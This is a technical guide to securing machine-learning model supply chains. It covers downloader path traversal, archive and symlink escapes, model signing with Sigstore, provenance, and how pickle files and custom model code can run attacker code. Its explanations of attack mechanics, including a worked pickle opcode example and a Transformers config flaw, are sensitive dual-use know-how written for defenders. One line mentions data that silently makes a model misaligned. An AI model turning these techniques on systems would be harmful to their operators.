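Anyone who can write to the artifact store can already replace the model, so attacking the download step gains them only access to other files. That gain is fairly small when the downloader runs in an init container, because the server has its own filesystem and only files on the shared volume remain after the downloader exits. But if the volume holds several models, someone with write access to one team's folder in the bucket could overwrite another team's model. The danger is greater when the downloader keeps running beside the server, or when an engineer runs it on a laptop with many other files.

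The registry downloader documented on pkg.go.dev uses the same KServe package, so a service can depend on this code even if no bucket appears in its deployment request.

It is unclear whether KServe has fixed the problem. Its list of changes from version 0.16.0 to the first release candidate of 0.18.0 includes path fixes for HTTPS downloads and for archives. No entry names the Google Cloud Storage downloader, though a change with another title may include the fix. The auditors published their test, so operators can run it against their version.

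The audit found the same mistake in the part of Kubeflow Pipelines that fetches input files for each step of a job. The security company Aikido (2026) reported it in Google's own Python storage library, in a function that downloads many objects at once, and in Google's Java library. Google fixed the Python library in version 3.10.0 and the Java library in version 2.63.0.

The model's address can cause a similar problem. Spring's *Arbitrary File Write via Path Traversal in ResourceCacheService* (2026) describes a Java library that used the text after `#` in the address as part of the cached file's name. If an application let customers supply model addresses, a customer could use that text to choose where the library wrote the file.

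Even a file with a harmless name can take down a node if it is big enough. Kubeflow Pipelines read whole objects into memory, and the store it used could hold objects of up to 50 TiB. The auditors noted that one such object could exhaust the machine's memory and stop everything else running there. A downloader should write to disk in small pieces and stop at a set limit. For the classifier, a limit of 20 GB would leave plenty of room.

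### Checking one path by hand

A downloader can prevent these escapes by checking each path before it writes, but the check is easy to get wrong. Suppose the model folder is `/mnt/models/v7` and the name, after the downloader removes the prefix, is `../v7-old/config.json`. Joining them gives `/mnt/models/v7/../v7-old/config.json`. The `..` moves up one level to `/mnt/models`, so the file would land at `/mnt/models/v7-old/config.json`, in a different version's folder.

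| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the joined path start with the model folder's path? | `/mnt/models/v7/../v7-old/config.json` and `/mnt/models/v7` | Accepts, wrongly |
| Does the resolved path start with the same characters as the model folder's path? | `/mnt/models/v7-old/config.json` and `/mnt/models/v7` | Accepts, wrongly |
| Is the resolved path inside the process's working directory? | `/mnt/models/v7-old/config.json` and `/` | Accepts, wrongly |
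| Is the resolved path inside the model folder, comparing whole folder names? | `mnt`, `models`, `v7-old` and `mnt`, `models`, `v7` | Rejects, correctly |

Even after the downloader has resolved the path, a check that compares characters can accept a file in `v7-old` when only `v7` is allowed, because both names begin with `v7`. Comparing whole folder names avoids this, and most programming languages have a library function for it.

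Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, really did check paths against the working directory, which is the folder from which a process interprets relative paths. According to CVE-2026-11816 in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, Keras versions before 3.14.0 compared the paths in an archive with this directory instead of the folder into which the archive was being unpacked. In containers, the working directory is often `/`, the top of the filesystem, which contains every path, so the check rejects nothing. A developer who tested the check from an ordinary project folder could have seen it reject a path outside that folder and concluded that it worked.

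Red Hat's entries in the same record list its KServe storage initializer, the image that downloads models, as affected. This means the image contains the vulnerable library, but not necessarily that the downloader ever calls the faulty function.

### Archives and links

KServe's code for unpacking tar archives did not check file paths. According to Aikido, this let an archive write files outside the intended folder in versions up to 0.16.0, and a separate flaw in HTTPS downloads let an attacker delete files. Version 0.17.0 fixed both flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15036* describes a similar flaw in MLflow's unpacking function.

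Symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another path, make archives harder to check. Suppose an archive unpacked into `/mnt/models/v7` contains a link called `assets` that points to `/mnt/models/shared`, followed by an ordinary file called `assets/config.json`. The file's path looks safe before unpacking because it appears to lead to `/mnt/models/v7/assets/config.json`. But the unpacker creates the link first, so it then writes the file to `/mnt/models/shared/config.json`.

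BentoML, a Python library for serving models, had this flaw until version 1.4.36. It checked where each link was but not where the link pointed, according to Intruder. Keras also had two flaws involving links. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-12060* traces one to a call that left out `filter="data"`, an option in Python's tar library that refuses unsafe entries. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-12638* covers the other, in which Keras checked the paths before unpacking, but Python failed to resolve very long chains of links while unpacking, so files could still end up outside the destination folder.

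A simple defence is to refuse archives that contain links, since a model rarely needs links. Storing the model as separate files is even simpler.

Links can also make a program read the wrong file. A model in ONNX, a standard format for moving models between machine-learning frameworks, can keep its weights in separate files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27489* describes how a link in a crafted model could make the ONNX library read files outside the model's folder. The link might point to the service's credentials file, for example. The attacker would still need a way to see what the library read, perhaps through the model's output. Ordinary bucket objects can't be links, so a malicious link would usually arrive in an archive, a Git repository or a container image.

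### Fixing which files a pod loads

The ticket company can start with a separate production bucket that only the release job can write to. If the job can create objects but not replace or delete them, someone with a leaked copy of its key still can't overwrite version 7.

Under this rule, correcting the misspelt team name requires releasing version 8. If the company released a complete new version every week, it would store about 728 GB of models a year, which costs little compared with running a GPU.

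The company also needs to know that production loads the files it evaluated. Before the evaluation job opens anything, it can compute the digest of every file and write a manifest, a list of file names and digests:

```
config.json         sha256:3f9a...
labels.pkl          sha256:b07c...
model.safetensors   sha256:91de...
```

The digests should be calculated before any file is loaded, because a malicious file that has already run could interfere with the calculation. The release job copies the files only if their digests still match the manifest. The manifest's own digest then goes into the deployment request, because someone who replaced the model in the bucket could also replace a digest stored only there.

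When a pod starts, the downloader checks the manifest against the deployment request, fetches only the listed files and compares their digests. An extra object someone planted in the bucket never reaches the disk. KServe's change list includes an option to download only selected files, which would help here. If a digest doesn't match, the init container exits with an error and Kubernetes does not start the server. At 1 GB per second, checking the classifier takes 14 seconds. For an archive, the downloader should compare the digest before unpacking, so an attacker can't exploit the unpacking code with a file that nobody approved.

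A digest identifies a file but does not show who approved it, which requires a signature. Nor does it make a bad file safe.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the base model's repository, then copying it to storage that the company controls. An engineer would download one pinned commit, record the digests and put the files in an internal mirror. Training jobs then don't need to contact the public hub, and a change of ownership there can't affect them. Somebody has to maintain the mirror, though, and if the original files were malicious, the copies will be too.

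The downloader still needs a correct path check, because a manifest can contain a bad name. Immediately before each write, it should resolve the name, following any links already on disk, and reject it if the result is outside the model folder. As a second barrier, Kubernetes can make the init container's own filesystem read-only and give it a volume that holds only this model, which leaves very few places where a stray file could be written.

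## Signing artifacts and recording where they came from

The manifest digest in the ticket company's deployment request fixes which files a pod loads. But a recorded digest can't show that the bytes were ever the right ones, a point Nesbitt (2026) makes about software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*. A signature ties files to the person, job or company that signed them, so a pod can reject files from anyone else.

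### Digests, keys and signatures

A hash function turns a file's contents, whatever their size, into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Even a tiny change to the contents gives a very different digest. For example, the digest of the word `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, while that of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

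Anyone can compute a digest, though, including an attacker. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature belongs to that message. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a signature that passes this check.

To sign 14 GB of weights, a signing tool hashes the files, lists the digests in a short text and signs that text. The signature covers every byte of the model, because changing any byte changes a digest on the list.

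Like the manifest's digest, the public key has to come from a place the attacker can't write to. Otherwise an attacker who can write to the store could replace the model, sign it with a new private key and swap in the matching public key.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a library and command-line tool for signing models of any format and size. OpenSSF published the tool in April 2025 and turned its signature format into a specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), that June. The tool signs a model in four steps:

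1. It computes the digest of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes a statement that lists each file's path and digest, in a format called in-toto, which many projects use for signed claims about software.
3. It signs the statement.
4. It saves the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in one file, `model.sig` by default.

That file is a Sigstore bundle, which has three layers, as described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The statement is at the centre, and an envelope around it adds the signature. The outer layer adds a public key or certificate, plus proof of an entry in a public log if the signer used Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The bundle is separate from the model files, so signing doesn't alter them.

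Signing the whole list of files is safer than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine version 5's tokenizer with version 7's weights, and every signature would pass even though nobody had approved the combination.

To verify a model, the tool checks the signature on the statement, then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the signed digests. The signer and the verifier must use the same hashing settings. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool skips Git's own files, such as those in `.git/`, and an operator can configure it to skip others. The signature doesn't cover skipped files, so an operator should never skip a file that the server might load. The tool also stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, unless the operator allows links.

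### A failed check on a three-file model

Suppose version 7 consists of the three files in the manifest from the previous section, and the release job has signed them. A store writer then changes one byte of `labels.pkl`. The digests here are invented and shortened:

| File | Signed digest | Digest of the file on disk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `3f9a...` | `3f9a...` | Yes |
| `labels.pkl` | `b07c...` | `e41b...` | No |
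| `model.safetensors` | `91de...` | `91de...` | Yes |

The signature on the statement is still valid because the attacker hasn't changed the statement. But one digest differs, so the tool rejects the whole model.

The attacker could edit the statement to list `e41b...`. All three digests would then match, but the signature would no longer be valid for the edited statement. The attacker could also sign the edited statement with a new key. The digests would still match and the signature would be valid under that key, so the verifier can reject the model only if it has been configured in advance with the expected signer.

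Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models, deleted its `config.json` and ran the check again, and the tool reported a mismatch.

### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Anyone who copies a long-lived private key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. Sigstore avoids this risk by issuing certificates (signed records that tie a public key to an identity) that last just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method as the default for every machine-learning pipeline.

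At the ticket company, the training job would prove its identity with a token from its cloud platform. On Google Cloud, that identity is a service account, such as `trainer@acme-ml.iam.gserviceaccount.com`. A person would log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account instead. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity. The tool signs the statement and records the event in Rekor, a public append-only log. It then adds the certificate and a proof of the log entry to the bundle, and nobody needs the private key again.

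The certificate has long expired by the time a pod starts in September, so the verifier uses the recorded signing time to confirm that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

The verifier also needs the expected signer's exact identity and the login provider that authenticates it. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a policy that accepts any signed model accepts models from almost anyone.

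The log can expose misuse but doesn't prevent it. If a thief uses the training job's token to sign a doctored model, the log records the signature under the job's name. Sigstore's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), advises signers to watch the log for their own identity, since misuse goes unnoticed if nobody reads the entries. Sigstore's own code can also fail. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a flaw that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

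A company that doesn't want its account names and release times in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore, or sign with an ordinary key or a certificate from its own certificate authority. The tool also works with hardware devices that hold the private key and make it much harder to copy, although an intruder who controls the signing machine may still be able to use the device to sign files.

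Signing keys suit isolated networks because the verifier needs only the public key and no outside service. For a company that already trains in the cloud, Sigstore is probably less work because there is no key to store or replace.

### An old version with a valid signature

Suppose the company withdrew version 5 because it had memorised customers' account numbers. Its signature is still valid because the files and the signer haven't changed. Someone who can replace objects in the store copies all of version 5's files, including `model.sig`, into `ticket-classifier/v7/`. When a pod starts, every digest matches the signed statement and the signature comes from the expected training job, so the pod serves version 5 as version 7.

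A basic OMS statement lists file paths and digests but not the model's version. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe an optional section for custom fields, which they plan to support later and hope will include details such as the model's version.

The deployment policy therefore has to specify the version as well as the signer. The manifest digest in the company's deployment request already does this, since version 5 has a different manifest. The signer's identity can also specify the version. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* gives an example policy that requires a signature from a particular GitHub workflow running at a particular version tag. If the company signed each model from a workflow tagged with that model's version, a policy that required the `v7` tag would reject version 5, provided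 nobody could move the tag.

A policy could instead accept version 7 or later. That blocks the attack, but it also stops an engineer from going back to version 6 when version 7 has a problem. Requiring an exact version allows a deliberate rollback and leaves a record of it in the deployment request.

Signing a model protects users against a malicious distributor altering it only if they verify the signature against the right identity. Even then, a malicious hub can deliver an old signed version under a new name. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore overstates the protection when it says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model.

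### How long hashing takes

Nearly all the time needed to sign a model goes into reading and hashing its files, because computing the signature takes very little time. The total is roughly the model's size divided by the hashing speed, which an engineer can measure by timing the tool on one large file. At 1 GB per second, the speed used in the earlier estimate of 14 seconds for the classifier, the 131.43 GB Llama 3.1 model in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* takes 2 minutes and 11 seconds.

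By default, the tool computes one SHA-256 digest per file. The classifier's weights are in a single file, so one processor core does nearly all the hashing. The tool can also split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which makes the signed list longer.

Eight cores hashing 1 GB per second each could reach 8 GB per second, but the disk may be slower. If it reads 2 GB per second, the classifier takes at least 7 seconds to hash and the Llama model at least 66. Loading a model of that size can take many minutes anyway, so a check at every pod start is usually practical.

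### Provenance and SLSA levels

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how and where an artifact was produced, and from what. A signature on a list of files doesn't provide this information. In SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, the purposes of provenance are to let users check that the build met their expectations and to let others rebuild the artifact.

In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) explains that SLSA provenance records the source repository, the commit and the build workflow. But if a package registry signs whatever people upload, a release pushed with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real one. If the ticket company's artifact store worked this way, someone with a leaked bucket key could upload a model from a laptop and get it signed. If production also required provenance from the training workflow at an approved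 commit, it would reject that model.

SLSA has four levels for the build process:

- **Level 0:** there is no provenance.
- **Level 1:** provenance exists, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
- **Level 2:** a hosted build platform generates the provenance and signs it.
- **Level 3:** the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build's own steps.

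For the classifier, the training job is the build. At level 3, a malicious package inside the job shouldn't be able to forge a provenance statement that names a different commit. The package can still change the weights, and the platform will then issue accurate provenance for a sabotaged model.

Models are also harder to check by rebuilding than ordinary software. Repeating a training run on GPUs is expensive and often produces different bytes, so a mismatch proves little and users mostly have to trust the record. For version 7, a useful record would include the digests of the ticket dataset and training image, and the exact commits of the training script and base model.

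### Claims about tests and licences

CoSAI's paper, approved in September 2025, extends signing to any claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, and a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Each claim carries the identity of whoever made it, and users decide which identities to trust.

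This would help the ticket company because each job has different information. The training job can sign a statement about the dataset it used, but it shouldn't sign claims about the model's accuracy. The evaluation job can sign a claim that version 7 passed the held-out tests, and the release job can reject any model without that claim. ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that these statements can use the same wrapper as an OMS signature.

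An admission policy can reject a model for reasons unrelated to tampering. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) shows a cluster refusing a correctly signed model because of its licence. The policy read the licence from a bill of materials, which lists what went into the model.

A signed claim can still be false. Under CoSAI's approach, users who discover a false claim can stop trusting its author, but this doesn't undo the damage. The approach works best when the author has a reputation to lose or belongs to the same company as the user.

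CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. At the basic level, a company signs its model as a set of opaque files. The next level adds signed links between a model and the things it depends on, such as its base model. The most advanced level adds detailed attestations and automated policies that check them. The ticket company can reach the basic level by adding a signing step to its training job. Beyond that, it can make only partial progress on its own, because a complete chain also needs a signature from the base model's publisher.

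### Where to verify

CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because someone could tamper with a model between training and publication. It recommends verifying as late as possible, ideally just before the model goes from disk into memory. The ticket company has four places to verify version 7:

| Place | What the check covers | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On entry to the store | Every uploaded file | Someone changes the files in the store later |
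| At cluster admission | The pod's specification, including any container images it names | Files in a bucket can change without any change to the specification |
| In the init container | The files that this pod downloaded | Someone changes them before the server opens them |
| In the loader | The bytes the server is about to use | The model server has to support it, and a check that runs after loading is too late |

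Checking files as they enter the store gives early warning of bad files and keeps them away from the other jobs that read the store. The training job should also verify the public base model if its publisher signs it.

An admission controller is a program that accepts or rejects a request before Kubernetes creates the pod. Kubernetes (2023) recommends Sigstore's policy controller for checking signatures on container images automatically. The same check works for a model packaged as an image. If the model is in a bucket, the pod specification contains only its address, so an ordinary admission check has no files to verify. The check can still require the pod to have an init container that verifies the files.

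Sigstore's model validation operator, a program that runs in the cluster, uses that approach. When someone creates a pod with a particular label, the operator adds an init container that verifies the model. If verification fails, the init container exits with an error and the server never starts.

Anyone who can create a pod without the label can skip the check, and adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. A company that relies on the operator therefore needs a separate admission rule that rejects unlabelled model servers. The company should also confirm that the verifying container runs after the one that downloads the model, because init containers run in order.

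For the ticket company, the init container is the most practical place for the main check, because a check there runs on the actual files and works with any model server. A check in the loader leaves less time for tampering, but the team would have to maintain it for every server it uses.

### The gap between check and use

An init container reads the files to verify them, and the model server opens them again later. If anyone can write to the volume in between, the server may load different bytes from the ones that were verified. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

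The gap between checking a file and loading it can last for months, because Kubernetes can restart a crashed container without replacing its pod, and it doesn't normally rerun the pod's init containers in that case. Suppose the pod verifies version 7 in June and the server loads it. In August, someone sending requests exploits a flaw in the server to run code there. The code overwrites `labels.pkl` on the shared volume and crashes the server. Kubernetes restarts the container, which loads the altered file without another check.

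Mounting the volume read-only in the server's container prevents this. In the pod's specification it takes one extra line:

```yaml
volumeMounts:
- name: model-storage
  mountPath: /mnt/models
  readOnly: true
```

The example pod in Sigstore's announcement of the operator omits this line, so anyone who copies the example gets a verified model on a volume that the server may be able to change.

A read-only mount restricts only the container that has it. If the volume is shared storage, another pod may mount it with write access and change the files. A temporary volume that belongs to a single pod is safer, as in KitOps' *Deploying a ModelKit to Kubernetes with the Kit Init Container*. An init container downloads the model to that volume, verifies it and exits. If every other container in the pod mounts the volume read-only, no container can then write to it through its own mount, though someone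 who controls the node can still change the files.

### Who signs and who verifies in 2026

By late 2026 several large publishers were signing their models, but few serving systems checked the signatures by default.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against tampering between training and signing. Its packaged inference services automatically verify the checksums of the files they download. But NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes signature checking as a separate manual procedure, in which the user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OMS tool.

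On Hugging Face, signing is up to the publisher. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to sign uploaded changes, and the site labels each change as verified, unverified or unsigned. Some companies also add OMS signatures. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all of its Command models on the site. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Users must verify the signatures themselves.

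In June 2026, Hugging Face also began letting automated jobs publish models using the job's identity instead of a stored token, according to its *Changelog*. This leaves one less secret to steal, but it only controls who can upload and doesn't sign the files.

Google and OpenSSF tested a prototype of a more automatic approach on Kaggle, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). In the prototype, the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload, verifies the signature and displays the result. This is easy for publishers, but someone who takes over an account can get a valid signature in the owner's name.

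Verification is less developed on the serving side. KServe's standard init container downloads and unpacks models, as Minimus' *kserve-storage-initializer* describes. It doesn't appear to check OMS signatures, so a company has to add that step. The KitOps init container can verify a signature, but only if the operator turns the check on.

Sigstore announced its Kubernetes operator in June 2025 as alpha software. Red Hat includes the operator in its signing product as a Technology Preview, which Red Hat's *Release Notes* for version 1.3.2 define as unsuitable for production. Red Hat still listed model signing and verification as a preview in version 1.4, but its advisory *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026) calls the product's command-line image for signing models generally available. An operations team can therefore get a supported tool for checking models by hand more easily than one that checks every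 pod.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect malicious code from a compromised repository. Only two verified every package they downloaded, even though signatures were common.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who vouched for the bytes, but not that they are safe. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model, assuming nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

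Suppose a malicious package in the ticket company's training image alters the weights just before the job saves them. The job then hashes the altered files and signs them under its real identity. Every later check passes because the files are what the job produced. Signing outside the job doesn't help if the signer simply accepts the job's output.

Training data can make a model unsafe even when the training code is clean. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

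Signed provenance records also help investigators after an attack. If a company discovers that someone compromised a container image it uses for training, the records show which models came from that image, so the team can withdraw those and keep the rest. Without the records, the company might have to retrain all its models.

Signing doesn't make a dangerous file format safer, so a signed `labels.pkl` can still run code. CoSAI suggests that a deployment policy can ban pickle files even when their signatures are valid. For the classifier, the team could store the list of team names as plain text instead.

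## How loading a model file can run code

The ticket classifier's model server loads `labels.pkl` with one line of Python, `pickle.load(file)`. A pickle file is a program, and Python runs it to rebuild whatever the author saved, even though the call looks as though it only reads data. Other files in a model artifact, including the configuration and the chat template, can also cause code to run, though less directly.

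### Pickle as a small machine

Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "virtual pickle machine". The program is a sequence of one-byte instructions called opcodes, some of which take an argument, such as a number or a name. The machine has no loops or conditions, so it runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP.

The machine keeps objects on a stack and in a memo. Most opcodes add objects to the top of the stack or take them off it. The memo is a numbered list of objects that the program will use again. When the machine reaches STOP, it returns the object left on the stack.

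The Python documentation shows the program that pickle produces for the pair `(1, 2)`. Apart from some bookkeeping, it pushes 1 onto the stack, pushes 2, replaces both with a pair and stops.

A harmless `labels.pkl` is nearly as simple. It pushes an empty dictionary, then the output numbers and team names, and puts them into the dictionary. It doesn't import or call anything.

### A file that prints one word

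Pickle is dangerous because it also has opcodes that import a function by name and opcodes that call it. This harmless 29-byte file uses one of each to print `hello`:

| Opcode | In the file | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | `c`, `builtins`, `print` | Imports the module `builtins` and pushes its `print` function | `print` |
| MARK | `(` | Pushes a marker | `print`, marker |
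| STRING | `S`, `'hello'` | Pushes the text | `print`, marker, `'hello'` |
| TUPLE | `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple, a fixed list, and removes the marker | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| REDUCE | `R` | Takes both objects, calls `print('hello')` and pushes the result | `None` |
| STOP | `.` | Returns the top object and ends | Empty |

The word appears on the screen at the REDUCE step. The `print` function returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", so the model server receives `None` instead of a dictionary of team names. It would probably crash, and somebody would investigate. But a more careful attacker could make the file discard the `None` and then build the correct dictionary, so the server would get the labels it expected and keep running.

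The same six opcodes can run a shell command if given a different function name and argument, as a harmless example on the *pickle* page of the Python documentation shows. The lack of loops and conditions barely limits an attacker, because Python has built-in functions that run any code passed to them as text.

A file can also do harm by changing objects that already exist. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a scanner for pickle-based models, sorts the risky opcodes into those that import, those that call and those that alter existing objects. A file could use the last group to change a setting or table that other code in the process relies on.

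### Why pickle can call functions

Pickle can call functions because rebuilding many objects requires it. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When a program saves an object of that class, pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When another program loads the file, pickle imports the function and calls it.

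*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safer loader for pickle models and gives the example of a machine-learning library with a `Tensor` class. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with the file's name. Loading the model therefore calls the function, as the library's developers intended.

Pickle saves functions and classes by name, without their code. According to the Python documentation, this is deliberate for classes, so that developers can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. Saving by name also makes an attack easy to write, because the file needs only the name of a function already installed in the container, and Python's standard library has many suitable ones. The attacker can write the opcodes by hand, without any class or `__reduce__` method, and pickle doesn't check where they came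 from.

Before version 2.3, released in 2003, Python's developers tried to restrict what a pickle could run by having the loading code check whether certain functions and classes had been marked as safe. According to comments in Python's source, they removed these checks because nobody had done enough security analysis to guarantee that they worked, and no use of pickle seemed to justify the effort. The documentation now tells users to load only pickles they trust.

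All of these calls happen before `pickle.load` returns, so a program that loads `labels.pkl` and then checks that the result is a dictionary checks too late. In the classifier's pod, the server loads the labels at start-up, so any code in the file runs before the first ticket arrives. The same code would already have run in the evaluation job, and it would run again on the laptop of an engineer who loaded the file to debug it.

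The safe way to inspect the file is `python -m pickletools labels.pkl`, which lists the opcodes without running them. The similar command `python -m pickle labels.pkl` loads the file, which runs them. A plain dictionary of numbers and names needs no imports, so a single import opcode in `labels.pkl` would be reason enough to reject it.

### Code or data, whole model or weights alone

Pickle is one of many formats for saving models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) classifies these formats in two ways. A format is code-based if it saves program objects directly, or data-based if it describes the model in a form such as JSON. A file is self-contained if one loading call can restore the model from it, or partial if it holds only some of the model, such as the weights.

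| Format | Code or data | What it holds | How code could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Code | The whole model or only weights | Loading runs the program in the file |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Data, sometimes with embedded Python code | The whole model | Lambda layers can contain Python code, which runs if the operator turns safe mode off |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Data | The whole model | The model's operations can use files and the network |
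| ONNX | Data | The whole model | Only through a flaw in the software that reads it, or an external library that adds operators |
| GGUF | Data | Weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template | A server may render the template unsafely, or its parser may have a memory error |
| safetensors | Data | Only weights | Only through a flaw in the parser, or through model code that comes from elsewhere |

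Digregorio and colleagues do not classify safetensors or GGUF, a popular format for running language models. Qin and colleagues call both data-based. Whether GGUF counts as self-contained is less clear, because the program that reads it must supply the code for the model's architecture. But Digregorio and colleagues count the JSON files of XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, as self-contained because their structure is already built into the library. By that reasoning, GGUF is self-contained too.

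A file that holds only weights can still run code when it is loaded. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, traditionally saves weights as a pickle, so an engineer who downloads only a model's weights may be downloading a file that can run a shell command. PyTorch can load such files with a restricted loader that refuses most functions.

A data-based format can also be unsafe. A SavedModel describes a graph of operations that TensorFlow runs. Some of those operations can read or write files, so a model can do harm without any Python code, and it may not do so until the first prediction. TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for models from untrusted sources. ONNX also stores a graph, but its standard operators are a limited set for machine-learning calculations, which makes arbitrary code execution unlikely.

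The safety of a data format also depends on what the loader does with the data. A JSON file can't run anything by itself, but if it names a Python function that the loader then imports and calls, it works much like a pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws of roughly this kind in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models.

Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and that nobody has observed a real attack through SavedModel or ONNX. This may be partly because pickle attacks are easy. If fewer companies accept pickle files, attackers will have more reason to try other formats.

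Formats that hold only weights also depend on separate code to use them. If that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights, the safe format does not remove the danger.

### Python files that come with a model

A configuration file can't describe a calculation that the Transformers library hasn't implemented, so models with unusual architectures come with their own Python files. If an operator sets `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers downloads those files and imports them, and importing a Python file runs it. The code has the same access to files, credentials and the network as the rest of the process. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories, has a similar setting called `trust_repo`.

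Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how many models come with such code. They collected the file lists of all the model repositories on five hubs. A repository counted if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file with a telltale name, such as `tokenizer.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. These are the results for the three largest hubs:

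| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The other two hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, have only 42 repositories between them, and all of those use custom code. Across the five hubs the total is just over 46,000.

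These shares are rough because they include any repository with an `__init__.py` file, even if nobody needs that file to load the model. They are also a poor guide to how often people run custom code, since one popular model can have more users than thousands of obscure ones. DeepSeek-R1, a very popular reasoning model from 2025, has a Python configuration file in its repository.

Siddiq and colleagues then examined the code in the repositories, which contained 128,487 Python files, many of them old scripts unrelated to loading. By tracing function calls from the files that load first, they narrowed these down to 67,009 files that could run during loading. They checked these files with Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep, which look for insecure programming, and with YARA, which searches for patterns associated with malware.

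Bandit flagged 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face and 31.9% of those on OpenCSG. Most of its findings were minor, such as the use of `assert`, a check that Python can skip. Semgrep flagged 4.6% on Hugging Face, and its most common finding, unsafe deserialization (often with pickle), was more worrying. A model can therefore have its weights in safetensors and still include a Python file that loads a pickle.

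YARA matched 7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face, but 83% of those matches were for a file format used in 3D design. Most of the other common matches were for code or data associated with virtual machines. None of this is good evidence of malware. The study shows that people run a lot of unreviewed code when they load models, and that much of it is carelessly written, but not how much is malicious.

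The researchers also read more than 600 online discussions about the two settings. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which fixes the version of the code that runs but does not make that code safe. None of the five hubs fully isolates custom code when a user loads a model.

The ticket classifier's base model has a common architecture, so the team can leave the setting off. If the team needs a model with custom code, an engineer could read the Python files at one pinned commit and copy them into the server's image. The code would then go through the same review and scanning as the company's other software.

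### A configuration field that bypassed the setting

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off has not always been enough. On June 4, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model run an attacker's code with the setting off. The original report, Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, traces it to three design decisions:

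1. Transformers copied every field in a model's `config.json` onto an internal configuration object, including fields that only the library itself was supposed to set.
2. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selected the code for attention, the calculation by which a language model relates the parts of a text to one another.
3. If the field's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded a Python package from that repository and imported it.

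The third step was meant for optimised GPU code that people share on Hugging Face, and it did not check `trust_remote_code`. The developers had partly foreseen the problem. The library ignored the public version of the field in a downloaded configuration, but not the internal version.

The library did remove the internal field when it saved a model, which would have made an attack on the ticket company hard to investigate. If the public base model's configuration had contained the field, the attacker's code would have run in the training job. The job would then have saved version 7 with a clean `config.json`, so anyone who inspected that version afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

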